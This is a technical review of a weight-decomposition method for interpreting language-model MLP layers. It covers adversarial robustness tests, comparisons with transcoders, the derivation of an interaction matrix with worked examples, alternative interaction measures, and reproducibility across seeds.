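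Olah runs into a similar difficulty when comparing a transcoder's Jacobian with the original layer's. The Jacobian is the table of how fast each output changes with each input. In the toy example, penalising differences between the two Jacobians got rid of the memorised feature. But Olah expects superposition to blur the Jacobian of a real layer. If a feature is spread over ten neurons, turning it on also brings in a little of everything else those neurons represent, and a good transcoder shouldn't copy that. So a good transcoder need not score perfectly on either test.

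Sharing the masks across the batch should stop the adversary from exploiting harmless noise, and it does in the simple model above. A given circuit pushes in different directions on different tokens, so the adversary can only exploit the average imbalance. Over $T$ tokens, it can add an extra shift of about $0.4\,n\varepsilon/\sqrt T$. This is about 16$\varepsilon$ for the 65,536 tokens in their test, far below the ordinary noise of 100$\varepsilon$.

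Independent noise is therefore an unlikely explanation for the results at 160 and 320 steps, since the adversary had to share its masks across the batch and still wrecked the predictions. But noise in a real model isn't fully independent, because text repeats itself and the same word may bring in the same noise each time. Applying the harmful masks found on one batch to fresh text could settle the matter. If the damage mostly disappears, the adversary was fitting the batch, but if it carries over, the decomposition has a systematic flaw.

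Bushnaq and colleagues say their decomposition is less robust than they would like and suspect that much better is possible. They admit they have no fully satisfying answer to how robust a decomposition must be. Their practical answer is that if it is unlikely to fail on the removals you would realistically make, and on the texts where you would make them, its failures elsewhere may not matter. They also acknowledge that the inactive circuits are slightly involved in producing the output. Leaving these circuits out makes the description only mostly faithful, which they accept because it also makes the description much shorter.

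This is a reasonable standard for editing a model. Their example is erasing some of a model's knowledge of biology by removing parts that matter only in biology texts. Someone making this edit knows exactly which parts they are removing and can measure the effect on other texts beforehand. Random masks are a poor substitute for that measurement because a real edit removes many related parts at once. A better general test would be to pick a few dozen topics, remove the parts specific to each, and check the predictions on everything else.

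It can also work for combining explanations, since the necessary combinations are known there too. One can take 2, 10 or 100 tokens from different texts, keep every part that is important on at least one of them, and check whether the predictions on each token are preserved. The published scores cover only the two extremes, 2.94 when keeping a single token's parts and 2.72 when keeping all the parts, so any problem would have to lie between them. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure whether their decomposition is robust enough to combine explanations. They suggest having the adversary target sums of parts that are important on other texts in the batch, which would add a similar test to training.

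The practical standard is least helpful to someone who wants to know how a layer is organised and has no removals in mind. They have no basis for choosing which combinations to test, and a decomposition that holds up under every likely edit could still divide the layer in the wrong places. For that purpose, I think a collapse under shared masks should count against the decomposition until someone explains it.

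### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also tested whether transcoders reproduce the same model better for the same number of active parts. They compared per-layer transcoders, which each imitate one MLP layer, and cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to the outputs of several layers. They replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured how much cross-entropy rose.

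Counting active parts fairly is hard, because VPD splits each MLP layer into two matrices and a cross-layer feature acts in several layers. The comparison therefore used three counts: active parts per matrix or transcoder, active parts involved in producing each MLP layer's output, and total active parameters. For a given count, VPD had the smaller rise in cross-entropy under all three measures.

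But VPD trains on the model's final predictions, while transcoders usually train on the output of each layer, so the test favoured VPD. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained the transcoders on the final predictions as well, VPD's overall advantage disappeared. This second comparison had three modes:

- In clean-input mode, each transcoder gets the activations of the original model.
- In error-propagating mode, each one gets activations that already contain the errors of the transcoders before it.
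- In single-layer mode, only one MLP layer is replaced at a time.

The best transcoders trained and tested in clean-input mode raised the cross-entropy by 0.18, and the best in error-propagating mode raised it by 0.32. VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in all three modes. With 16 active features per layer, a clean-input transcoder raised it by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD. A transcoder can therefore be the better choice if the only goal is a sparse substitute that predicts well under known conditions.

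The transcoders raised the cross-entropy 3 to 20 times as much in modes they hadn't been trained in. Those trained on clean inputs raised it by 2.9 to 3.5 when their inputs contained errors from earlier transcoders, and those trained with these errors raised it by 1.6 to 2.2 on clean inputs. If a transcoder had learned only what its layer does, the mode would make little difference. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that those trained with errors had partly learned to compensate for the mistakes of earlier transcoders, which the original model doesn't do.

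Transcoders trained one layer at a time were the most robust. Each raised the cross-entropy by 0.13 to 0.19 when tested alone, clearly less than VPD did, and all four together raised it by 0.56 to 0.99.

VPD's stability is a real advantage, but the comparison slightly favours it. Its training masks random subsets of the matrices, which creates conditions much like all three modes, as Bushnaq and colleagues point out. Each transcoder was trained in only one mode. A transcoder trained on a random mixture of the modes would be a fairer comparison, and might be much less brittle.

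Even with more varied training, the parts may not reproduce the model's mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies a small logical network whose circuits are known. Where the network computes something in several steps, the cross-layer transcoder can replace them with a sum of one-step shortcuts that match the network's behaviour. The LessWrong version traces this to the transcoder's training loss and reports evidence of it in real language models. VPD is less able to form such shortcuts because each of its subcomponents belongs to a single matrix and has to work with the rest of that matrix's weights.

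## Measuring nonlinear interactions between parts

A decomposition can find the right parts and still leave open how they work together. The parts of an Up matrix simply add up, but each neuron then applies its nonlinear function to the total. A subcomponent of the Down matrix reads a weighted sum of the results. If its read vector is $v$, its activation is

$$\sum_i v_i\,\sigma\Big(b_i+\sum_c U_{i,c}\,a_c\Big),$$

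where $a_c$ is the activation of Up subcomponent $c$, $U_{i,c}$ is how strongly $c$ writes to neuron $i$, and $b_i$ is whatever else the neuron receives. Every Up subcomponent can appear inside every $\sigma$. In the worst case, explaining a single Down subcomponent would mean studying all the Up subcomponents together.

To trace circuits, Bushnaq and colleagues multiply a part's activation by how fast a later part's activation changes with it. They point out that this measures how strongly one part influences another, but not how the later activation is computed. For example, the ReLU neuron that gets −5 from the rest of the layer and 2 and 4 from two parts outputs 1. Its slope is 1 at that point, so the method attributes 2 and 4 to the parts. But deleting either part lowers the output by only 1, because the output can't fall below zero. A circuit diagram would show two separate contributions,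 even though the neuron fires only when both parts are present.

### Whether unrelated circuits avoid each other

Bushnaq and colleagues think the situation is probably much better than the worst case, because training should separate unrelated circuits that would otherwise interfere with each other. They expect interactions mainly within groups of related subcomponents, such as those for closing brackets, and between a few subcomponents that are almost always active and all the others.

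The argument is sound, but the pressure it describes is weaker than it may seem. Circuits that are never active together, like those in the ping-pong construction, can't interfere with each other, so this pressure doesn't push them onto separate neurons. Even circuits that are sometimes active together may do each other little harm. If two circuits are each active on 1% of tokens, independently of each other, both are active on only one token in 10,000. A model with too few neurons may perform better by sharing them between the two circuits, despite the occasional error.

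It is also hard to say which circuits are unrelated. Bushnaq and colleagues judge this from their interpretations of the subcomponents, many of which seem specialised to very different contexts. But if two parts turn out to interact strongly, a researcher can decide afterwards that they were related. A fair test would fix the list of unrelated pairs before measuring interactions, using only the text on which the parts are active.

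The published evidence is a histogram of interaction scores for layer 0, where most entries are far below 1, the score of a part with itself. This agrees with the argument, but the histogram would probably look similar even if the circuits were not organized to limit their interactions. On an average token, 44.6 of layer 0's 3,709 alive subcomponents are active, or 1.2%. If the same rate holds for the Up matrix, and its parts fire independently with equal strength and write to the neurons in random directions, the part of the score that compares write vectors would be about 0.64, the value for two long vectors of random, normally distributed numbers. The score for a typical pair would then be about 0.012 × 0.64 ≈ 0.008, so rare firing is enough to make most entries tiny.

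A shuffled control would be more informative. It exchanges the write vectors among the parts, rescales each to the length of the one it replaces, and leaves the activations unchanged. If the model keeps unrelated circuits apart, pairs that often fire together but have unrelated roles should score lower with their real write vectors than with shuffled ones.

### Deriving the interaction matrix

The scores in that histogram come from the interaction matrix of Bushnaq and colleagues. On token $t$, subcomponent $c$ adds $U_{i,c}\,a_{t,c}$ to the pre-activation of neuron $i$. Multiplying this by the causal importance $g_{t,c}$ discounts tokens where the model doesn't need the subcomponent:

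$$P_{i,t,c}=U_{i,c}\,g_{t,c}\,a_{t,c}.$$

To see how much two subcomponents meet, we can multiply the sizes of their contributions at each neuron and token, add up the products, and divide by the same sum for $c$ with itself:

$$I_{c,c'}=\frac{\sum_{i,t}|P_{i,t,c}|\,|P_{i,t,c'}|}{\sum_{i,t}|P_{i,t,c}|^2}.$$

Each contribution is a number that depends only on the neuron times a number that depends only on the token. The sums therefore split into two factors, which is the form that Bushnaq and colleagues give:

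$$I_{c,c'}=\underbrace{\frac{\sum_i|U_{i,c}|\,|U_{i,c'}|}{\sum_i|U_{i,c}|^2}}_{\text{weight overlap}}\;\times\;\underbrace{\frac{\sum_t|g_{t,c}a_{t,c}|\,|g_{t,c'}a_{t,c'}|}{\sum_t|g_{t,c}a_{t,c}|^2}}_{\text{activation overlap}}.$$

The weight overlap is large when the two subcomponents write to the same neurons, and the activation overlap is large when they are active and important on the same tokens. The score depends on both overlaps, so two subcomponents that write to the same neurons but are never active together correctly score zero.

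A small example has two neurons, two tokens and two subcomponents, A and B, with all importances equal to 1. Subcomponent A has write vector (2, 1) and activations 1 and 2 on the two tokens. Subcomponent B has write vector (1, 2) and activations 3 and 0.

| | Added by A (neuron 1, neuron 2) | Added by B (neuron 1, neuron 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 2, 1 | 3, 6 |
| Token 2 | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

The weight overlap is $(2\times1+1\times2)/(2^2+1^2)=0.8$ in both directions, because the write vectors have the same length. The activation overlap is $3/5$ for A and $3/9$ for B. So $I_{A,B}=0.8\times0.6=0.48$ and $I_{B,A}=0.8\times0.33=0.27$.

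Each part scores 1 with itself, on the diagonal of the matrix. The two directions differ because each row is measured against the part it belongs to. B's contributions are larger overall, so the interaction is larger relative to A than to B. Bushnaq and colleagues intend this asymmetry. If one part pushes a neuron much harder than another does, the weaker part's effect depends heavily on the stronger one, but not the other way round.

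Multiplying the two scores for a pair cancels the difference in size between the parts. The square root of $I_{c,c'}I_{c',c}$ is the cosine similarity between the two tables of absolute contributions, which is 0.36 for A and B. It always lies between 0 and 1, so at most one of the two scores can exceed 1. The similarity is worth computing alongside the original matrix because it shows whether a large entry comes from real overlap or mostly from one part being bigger.

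### Two points to settle before computing it

The numerator of the activation overlap should have $g_{t,c}$ in the first place and $g_{t,c'}$ in the second, as in the web version by Bushnaq and colleagues, but some copies of the text have $g_{t,c}$ in both. Code with the wrong index would count $c'$ on every token where $c$ is important, even if $c'$ wasn't important there.

The definition of the activation matters more. Bushnaq and colleagues use $V\cdot x$ in some places and $\lVert U\rVert\,(V\cdot x)$ in others. The second makes activations comparable between subcomponents. They don't say which one goes into the interaction matrix. The following check, which isn't in their paper, shows that it should be $V\cdot x$.

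Multiplying a subcomponent's write vector by 10 and dividing its read vector by 10 leaves the subcomponent unchanged, so this rescaling should not change any score. Suppose we do this to part B. Its write vector becomes (10, 20) and its activations $V\cdot x$ become 0.3 and 0. The weight overlap in $I_{A,B}$ rises from 0.8 to 8 while the activation overlap falls from 0.6 to 0.06, so the score stays at 0.48. If the activation included the length of $U$, the activation overlap would stay at 0.6 and the score would rise to 4.8.

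With that definition, the matrix would partly reflect how training divided each subcomponent's size between $U$ and $V$, which VPD doesn't determine. Bushnaq and colleagues give the contribution to a neuron as $U_{i,c}\,g\,a$, which is correct only without the extra length, so they probably used $V\cdot x$. Their released code could confirm this. Anyone computing the matrix can test their version by shifting size between $U$ and $V$ in a few subcomponents and checking that the matrix stays the same.

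### Blocks and stripes

Bushnaq and colleagues draw the matrix as a heatmap, with entries capped at 1 and subcomponents grouped by component. Many of the large entries form square blocks along the diagonal, which are interactions within a component. Many others form vertical and horizontal stripes, which Bushnaq and colleagues attribute to a small set of subcomponents that interact with almost everything.

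The blocks result partly from how the clusters and the score are defined. The clustering groups subcomponents that are active on the same tokens, and activation overlap is one of the two factors in the score. Members of a component therefore tend to score highly with each other even if their write vectors are no more alike than those of other parts. Plotting the weight overlap alone would show whether they also share neurons more than other pairs do.

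This doesn't mean that the groups are wrong. *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* (Mayner) tested ways of grouping subcomponents in 20 decompositions of toy networks with known mechanisms. Grouping by co-activation scored 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. A group can also be real even if its members never contribute to the same neuron, for instance if they supply separate pieces of information about the same kind of text.

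Vertical and horizontal stripes have different causes. We can see this by giving two parts the same write pattern and varying only how often and how strongly they fire.

| Part $c$ | Part $c'$ | $I_{c,c'}$ | $I_{c',c}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength 1 on 1% of tokens | Strength 1 on every token | 1 | 0.01 |
| Strength 0.01 on every token | Strength 1 on 1% of tokens | 1 | 0.01 |

The always-active part in the first row scores 1 in the row of every narrow part that writes to the same neurons, which produces a vertical stripe. It does affect the conditions under which those parts work. In the second row, the always-active part is a hundred times weaker than the narrow one. The entries in its own row are large because they are measured against its tiny contributions, and this produces a horizontal stripe. It hardly affects anything, so calling it highly interacting would be misleading.

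### What a count of large entries can mean

The number of heatmap entries above a threshold depends heavily on choices that have little to do with the model. For parts A and B, both entries are above a threshold of 0.25, one is above 0.4, and neither is above 0.5. The entries for the two directions of a pair can never both be above 1.

The number of alive parts also affects how entangled the matrix looks. With $n$ alive parts, ten always-active ones fill about $10/n$ of the matrix with vertical stripes, which is 5% for 200 parts but 0.5% for 2,000. The smaller matrix looks ten times as entangled, although both have the same ten always-active parts. Lowering the threshold for "alive" makes a matrix look less entangled, because it adds rarely active parts whose entries are mostly near zero. A comparison between layers should therefore report the number of alive parts and count interactions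 with and without the always-active ones. This applies to layer 1, where Bushnaq and colleagues saw particularly many interactions.

A more basic problem is that the formula takes absolute values, so it ignores the signs of the contributions. Suppose two parts contribute 5 and 3 to a ReLU neuron that has no other input. The neuron outputs 8, the sum of what it would output for each part alone. If the contributions are 5 and −3, it outputs 2. Alone, the parts would give 5 and 0, so the negative part has no effect by itself but lowers the output by 3 when the other is present. Only the second pair interacts, yet both pairs get the same scores, 0.6 in one direction and 1.67 in the other.

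The matrix also treats every neuron alike, so a neuron whose column of the Down matrix is nearly zero counts as much as one that strongly affects the model's next prediction.

Low scores are somewhat easier to interpret than high ones. If two parts never push the same neuron on the same token, they can't interact there. But the score is an average, so a pair that interacts strongly on a few rare tokens can still score low. The matrix is most useful for deciding which pairs to examine with a more exact test.

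### Mixed differences

The standard way to measure an interaction is to compare four cases: both parts present, each one missing, and both missing. If the rest of the layer contributes $b$ to a neuron and the parts contribute $p$ and $q$, the mixed difference is

$$D=\sigma(b+p+q)-\sigma(b+p)-\sigma(b+q)+\sigma(b).$$

It is zero if the effect of deleting one part is the same whether or not the other is there. For a ReLU neuron, the result depends on the background $b$ as well as on the parts:

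| Background | $D$ for contributions 5 and 3 | $D$ for contributions 5 and −3 |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

The interaction matrix gives the same scores in all six cases. The model that VPD decomposed uses GELU, which hardly changes the results for contributions this large. With GELU and a background of 0, the mixed differences are 0.004 and −3.04.

Small contributions behave differently, because GELU is curved around zero. If $p$ and $q$ are small,

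$$D\approx\sigma''(b)\,p\,q,\qquad \sigma''(b)=\varphi(b)\,(2-b^2),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The product $pq$ explains why a measure based on multiplying contributions makes some sense. What the interaction matrix lacks is the factor $\sigma''(b)$, which is 0.80 at a pre-activation of 0 and only −0.03 at 3 or −3. Weighting each neuron and token by this curvature would be a natural improvement, though an untested one. The score would then no longer split into a weight factor and an activation factor, so it would take more computation.

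Even when interactions are measured exactly, two parts can interact at single neurons without interacting in the layer as a whole. Suppose one ReLU neuron receives $p+q$, where $p$ and $q$ are the two parts' contributions, another receives $-(p+q)$, and the Down matrix subtracts the second output from the first. The result is always $p+q$, so the parts don't interact in the layer's output. Yet when $p=5$ and $q=-3$, the mixed difference at each neuron is −3, and the two cancel only after the subtraction. It is therefore better to compute the mixed difference of the whole MLP output and take the length of the resulting vector.

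One can also run the rest of the model and compute the mixed difference of a final prediction. This shows whether the interaction affects the prediction, but the result also reflects every later nonlinear step. For example, suppose a token starts with probability 0.5 and two parts that share no neurons each add 2 to its log-odds. Its probability is 0.88 with one part and 0.98 with both, so the mixed difference is 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.5 = −0.28, even though the mixed difference in log-odds is zero. A prediction-level test should therefore use log-odds or raw token scores, and a layer-level test is still needed to show where the interaction happens.

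Measuring every pair is feasible for a sample of tokens. The published average is about nine important subcomponents per matrix on each token. Nine subcomponents form 36 pairs, so a full set of mixed differences takes 46 runs: one with everything present, nine with one subcomponent missing, and 36 with two missing. The layer-level version only requires rerunning the MLP layer.

The user also has to decide whether to leave the supposedly unimportant parts on or delete them during these runs. Leaving them on measures the interaction in the model as it ran, while deleting them measures it in the short explanation. VPD's training makes the output similar in both cases when all the important parts are present, but it doesn't ensure this when one is missing. If the mixed differences change a lot between the two cases, the supposedly unimportant parts are involved in the interaction.

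No one has published such a measurement for the 67-million-parameter model. Mayner planned an exact comparison of interactions in that model, but it required 256 matched pairs of subcomponents in each condition. The groups formed by co-activation yielded none, so the comparison produced no result.

### Deleting a part or replacing it

A part that is active on every token is a problem for any test based on deletion. If it always lowers a thousand neurons' pre-activations by exactly 3, deleting it puts the model in a state that never otherwise occurs, and the part will appear to interact with every other part that uses those neurons. But one could equally describe it as a constant offset that carries no information for other parts to respond to.

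MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, in *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, propose a framework that treats such parts differently. They replace an input with values drawn from other data points and average over the results. The interaction is whatever remains of the output after subtracting the overall average and the separate effect of each input. For a function that multiplies two inputs, $f(x,y)=xy$, this gives

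$$(x_0-\bar x)(y_0-\bar y)-\operatorname{Cov}(x,y),$$

where $x_0$ and $y_0$ are the current values and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages. If the inputs are usually 1 on average and uncorrelated, and are now 3 and 2, the interaction is 2 × 1 = 2. For a linear function it is always zero. When the inputs are independent, the general formula is the mixed difference with averages in place of deletions.

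For subcomponents, this means replacing a part's activation with its activation on other tokens. The part that always subtracts 3 would then have no interactions, because the replacement equals the original. An always-active part whose strength varies would keep the interactions caused by that variation. So the choice between deleting and replacing can determine whether a heatmap has stripes. Deletion is more suitable when the goal is to remove parts from the model, and replacement when it is to understand how the model combines information about its input.

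MacLeod and colleagues also suggest checking a whole set of parts at once by comparing the effect of deleting them all together with the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone. This takes only 11 runs for nine parts. A mismatch means that some of the parts interact, but it doesn't identify which ones. If the two match, either the parts don't interact or their interactions cancel out.

Measuring interactions can reveal backup mechanisms that single deletions miss. MacLeod and colleagues give the example of classifying a sentence as French, where replacing one word barely changes the answer but replacing all of them does change it. Two parts that back each other up would behave the same way. If either part alone is enough to produce an output of 1, deleting one has no effect but deleting both lowers the output to 0, so the mixed difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

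### A measure from crosscoders

Researchers who split activations face the same question about their features. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) studies crosscoders, which learn one set of features to rebuild the activations of many layers at once. The measure comes from asking how far one would go wrong by pretending that a single feature drives each neuron. For each neuron and token, the method picks the feature $i$ with the largest contribution to the pre-activation, called the dominant feature. The interaction of any other feature $j$ with it at neuron $k$ is

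$$\frac{\lVert d_k\rVert}{N}\,|p_{k,j}|,$$

where $p_{k,j}$ is the contribution of $j$ to the neuron, $d_k$ is the neuron's column of the Down matrix, and $N$ is a typical activation size that makes layers comparable.

The crosscoder measure improves on the interaction matrix by giving more weight to neurons with a larger effect on the layer's output. It also gives an upper limit on the mixed difference of two parts, because it uses the contribution that is smaller in size. Deleting a contribution of size $|p|$ from a ReLU neuron changes its output by at most $|p|$, so the mixed difference can't be larger than the size of the smaller contribution. (For GELU the limit is about 1.26 times that.) Very weak parts get low scores, which would remove the misleading horizontal stripes. But the measure still ignores signs, so contributions of 5 and 3 score the same as 5 and −3.

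The paper also describes a more exact version based on Shapley–Taylor indices, which average the mixed difference over many possible backgrounds. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives contributions of 2, 4 and −5 from three features. The mixed difference of the first two is 0 without the third feature and 1 with it. The index weights these cases by two thirds and one third, which gives 0.33. This is a fair average over hypothetical situations, but the third feature was present when the neuron ran, so 1 is the value to report when explaining that token.

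The number of runs needed to compute the indices exactly grows exponentially with the number of features, so the paper estimates them by sampling. Removing features according to the indices had qualitatively similar effects to removing them according to the measure that needs less compute. This is some evidence that a rough measure can find the features that matter, but it doesn't validate the scores of individual pairs.

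The amount of interaction measured depends on the chosen parts. In a small model trained on children's stories, the dominant feature supplied on average 30% of the total absolute contribution to a neuron. Penalizing the other contributions during crosscoder training raised this to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 80% with a 20% increase in error. Labels written by a language model fitted the features about as well as before. The model was unchanged, so much of the interaction in the ordinary crosscoder came from the way it split the activations.

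The features with less interaction also explained more on their own. With only the dominant feature at each neuron kept in the middle layer, a crosscoder with a moderate penalty on interactions retained 63% of the performance that its full set of features recovered, compared with 10% for the ordinary crosscoder. With a stronger penalty, however, the full set of features recovered only about half as much performance as the ordinary crosscoder's full set.

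Weight decompositions have less freedom to remove interactions this way, because their parts must add up to the model's own matrices. Someone could still add such a penalty to VPD and measure how far the interaction scores fall before the output gets worse. Training would have optimised the scores in that run, so a low score would no longer be evidence that the model's circuits are separate.

### Layers whose interactions can be read from the weights

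All of these measures need data because the effect of an ordinary neuron's nonlinear function depends on its background. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, study a kind of layer that avoids this. A bilinear layer is a gated layer without the activation function, so each neuron just multiplies two weighted sums of the input. If neuron $i$ reads along $a_i$ and $b_i$ and writes along $p_i$, the layer's output in any direction $u$ is

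$$\sum_i (u\cdot p_i)(a_i\cdot x)(b_i\cdot x)=x^\top Q\,x,\qquad Q=\sum_i (u\cdot p_i)\,a_i b_i^\top .$$

The entries of $Q$ measure how strongly each pair of inputs interacts. Only the symmetric part of $Q$ affects the output, so we can replace $Q$ with the average of $Q$ and its transpose. The mixed difference of two input directions $r$ and $s$ is then exactly $2\,r^\top Q\,s$, whatever else is in the input, so we can compute it without choosing a background or running the layer on text.

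The interaction between two inputs can differ sharply from what their overlap in neurons suggests. Suppose a neuron computes $(x_1+x_2)(x_1-x_2)$. Both inputs feed both factors, so any measure of shared neurons would indicate a strong interaction. But the product is $x_1^2-x_2^2$, which has no term containing both inputs, so they don't interact.

Pearce and colleagues split $Q$ into its eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions $v_j$ such that the output equals $\sum_j\lambda_j\,(v_j\cdot x)^2$, with no interactions between different directions. In small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, only a few eigenvectors had a sizeable effect, and they often looked like recognisable strokes. Keeping only a handful per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The most important eigenvectors were similar between training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

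However, the eigenvectors are specific to one output direction $u$. A different $u$ gives a different $Q$, and usually no single set of directions removes the interactions for all outputs. Whether two parts of a layer interact can therefore depend on the output, even when the interaction can be computed exactly from the weights.

Pearce and colleagues used the same approach in a language model, with sparse-autoencoder features as inputs and outputs. They found a small circuit that reverses the predicted sentiment after the word "not". This interaction is the circuit's function, so a decomposition that removed the interaction would be wrong.

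Bilinear layers perform better than ReLU layers in language models and only slightly worse than the gated layers in common use. Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear layers reached the same loss as gated layers for the same training time, and marginally higher loss for the same amount of data. Someone training a model for interpretability research could reasonably choose bilinear layers, but they don't help with an existing GELU model, whose interactions must still be measured on data. Bilinear layers also require data to find out how often their interactions occur, since a large entry in $Q$ has no effect if the two inputs never appear together.

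## Repeating the decomposition and trying it where the answer is known

The interaction scores of an MLP layer apply only to the parts that one training run found. If a second run with another random seed splits the same weights differently, its interaction scores will differ as well. Repeating the run shows how much of a result depends on the seed. But a flaw in the method could produce the same wrong parts every time, so it also makes sense to try the method on small networks whose mechanisms researchers already know.

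### How similar two runs are

Researchers usually compare runs by their mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. For every vector in run $A$, one finds the most similar vector in run $B$, then averages these best scores:

$$\text{MMCS}(A,B)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\ \max_{b\in B}\ \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

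Comparing whole pieces is stricter than comparing only their read or write vectors, because both directions have to match. Suppose one run splits the 2-by-2 identity matrix along the axes and another splits it along the diagonals. Each write vector is then 45 degrees from its nearest counterpart in the other run, and so is each read vector, which gives an MMCS of 0.71 for either set. The cosine similarity of two rank-one matrices is the cosine similarity of their read vectors times that of their write vectors, so the whole pieces score only 0.5.

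Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD on their language model with five different seeds, and did the same for four kinds of transcoder.

| What they compared | MMCS between seeds | MMCS at initialisation |
|---|---|---|
| VPD write vectors | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| VPD read vectors | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| VPD whole rank-one pieces | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| VPD components (groups of subcomponents) | 0.32 | not given |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on its layer's output | 0.81 | not given |
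| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on layer outputs | 0.61 | not given |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on final predictions | 0.44 | not given |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on final predictions | 0.35 | not given |

The values at initialisation are the scores of untrained parts, which are above zero because MMCS keeps only the best match. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in absolute value, but the best match among 3,072 random directions reaches about 0.13. VPD's scores are far above this, so the runs agree more than chance would explain.

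This baseline is too easy to beat, however, because only the trained parts have to add up to the model's weights. For example, a matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second unchanged can be split exactly using any two perpendicular read vectors. If one split uses read vectors at 30 and 120 degrees and another uses 60 and 150 degrees, their write vectors match with a cosine similarity of 0.99, because the matrix stretches nearly everything towards the first axis. Both splits are arbitrary, and the agreement comes from the matrix. A fairer baseline would compare random splits that add up to the model's own matrices.

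The sign convention can also distort the scores, because two runs can find the same part with the signs of $U$ and $V$ both flipped. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) avoids this problem by using the absolute value of the cosine similarity. If the VPD comparison used signed values, 0.48 and 0.52 are too low. The score for whole pieces is unaffected, because the two sign changes cancel.

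An average of 0.48 could mean that every write vector has a mediocre match, or that half match at 0.84 and the other half match no better than chance. In the second case, one could keep the parts that recur and distrust the rest. The same paper therefore also reports the share of features whose best match exceeds 0.7 and, as a stricter test, the share whose encoder and decoder vectors both match. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) picks one run as an anchor and counts how many of the other runs contain each of its features. With five VPD runs, every part of the anchor run would get a count from zero to four. This count would be more useful than the average for studying a particular part.

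### Why transcoders agree more

Ordinary transcoders score much higher than VPD, but the training signal seems to explain much of the gap. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained per-layer transcoders on the model's final predictions, as VPD does, the transcoders' score fell from 0.81 to 0.44. An ordinary transcoder has to match the 768 numbers in a layer's output on each token. Training on the final prediction constrains it less, because different internal changes can have the same effect on that prediction.

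Some of the agreement may also arise because transcoders recover single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that most transcoder features that recur between seeds in one layer of Gemma 3 4B are single neurons. Even with a million features, only about 22,000 were stable, close to the total of 20,480 when each neuron is counted once per sign. If the same holds in the smaller model, the score of 0.81 partly measures how reliably transcoders rediscover neurons, which anyone can read directly. The stable VPD parts also need to be checked against single neurons before their recurrence counts as evidence for the decomposition.

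### Many equally good decompositions

Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much the low scores matter. They suggest that there may be no single correct decomposition, and that many different sets of parts could be equally faithful to the network, because many different settings of a network's weights produce the same behaviour (known as degeneracy). They regard consistency between seeds as desirable, but think properties such as mechanistic faithfulness are probably closer to what a decomposition should achieve.

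One fixed network can have many good descriptions because, on a given input, we can change its weights in many directions without affecting the output. This leaves some freedom in where to draw the boundaries between parts. The fact that many networks can do the same task isn't enough to show this. The identity matrix is the extreme case, where every perpendicular split is equally good if the inputs are spread over the whole plane.

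In that example, however, the correct answer is a single rank-two component, which is the same however it is split. If different splits explained the low scores, grouping subcomponents into components should remove most of the disagreement, but it raises the score only from 0.28 to 0.32. Poor grouping could be the reason, since Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune the clustering carefully, but so far there is little sign that the runs agree on the components.

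Degeneracy, where different decompositions describe the weights equally well, is one possible reason the runs differ. Another is that training stops at different imperfect answers. The two are hard to separate here because the published decomposition breaks down under a strong adversary, so the runs may not be good descriptions in the first place. Comparing all five runs under the same attack would help. If the more robust runs also resemble each other more, incomplete training is the likelier cause.

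If the degeneracy reply is right, a single run supports weaker claims. Bushnaq and colleagues present parts with the desired properties as strong candidates for the network's true mechanisms, provided one accepts that such mechanisms exist. If many sets of parts are equally good, a part from one run is a piece of one valid description among many. Saying that the model has a mechanism for closing brackets would then require evidence that the other valid descriptions also contain one. Claims about how many parts a layer has, or how strongly they interact, would need the same kind of evidence. Claims about the effect of deleting a part are more secure, because one can measure that effect in the model even if another run would not have found the same part.

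Two parts can also look different and do the same thing. The read vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.71, but they give the same activation on every input whose second coordinate is zero. For this reason, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether matched features from two runs have the same effect on the output, and recommends reporting the number of pairs that pass alongside the number with high cosine similarity. In the image model DINOv2, the share of pairs that pass rises from layer 6 to layer 11. The test would suit VPD well because both runs decompose the same weights, so one can subtract each part of a matched pair separately from the original matrix and compare how the model's predictions change on the same text. If most pairs passed despite a low cosine similarity, the degeneracy reply would become much more convincing.

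### Giving the method more room

Another way to repeat a run is to change the number of subcomponents. With more features, sparse autoencoders and transcoders tend to show feature splitting, where one general feature breaks into several narrow ones. In the extreme case, they could store a separate feature for every training example. VPD should resist this for the same reason it avoids lookup tables, which is that the narrow parts left on by the masks would make the output wrong.

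Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half, one, two and four times as many subcomponents as in their main run, from 19,456 to 155,648. The number of alive subcomponents stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and reconstruction quality were roughly the same. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all their features whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000. VPD's stable count is good evidence that the method doesn't use extra subcomponents just because they are available, especially since its frequency penalty favors splitting parts that are often active. Bushnaq and colleagues report the same pattern in every other model they decomposed, including toy networks and a small model trained on simple stories.

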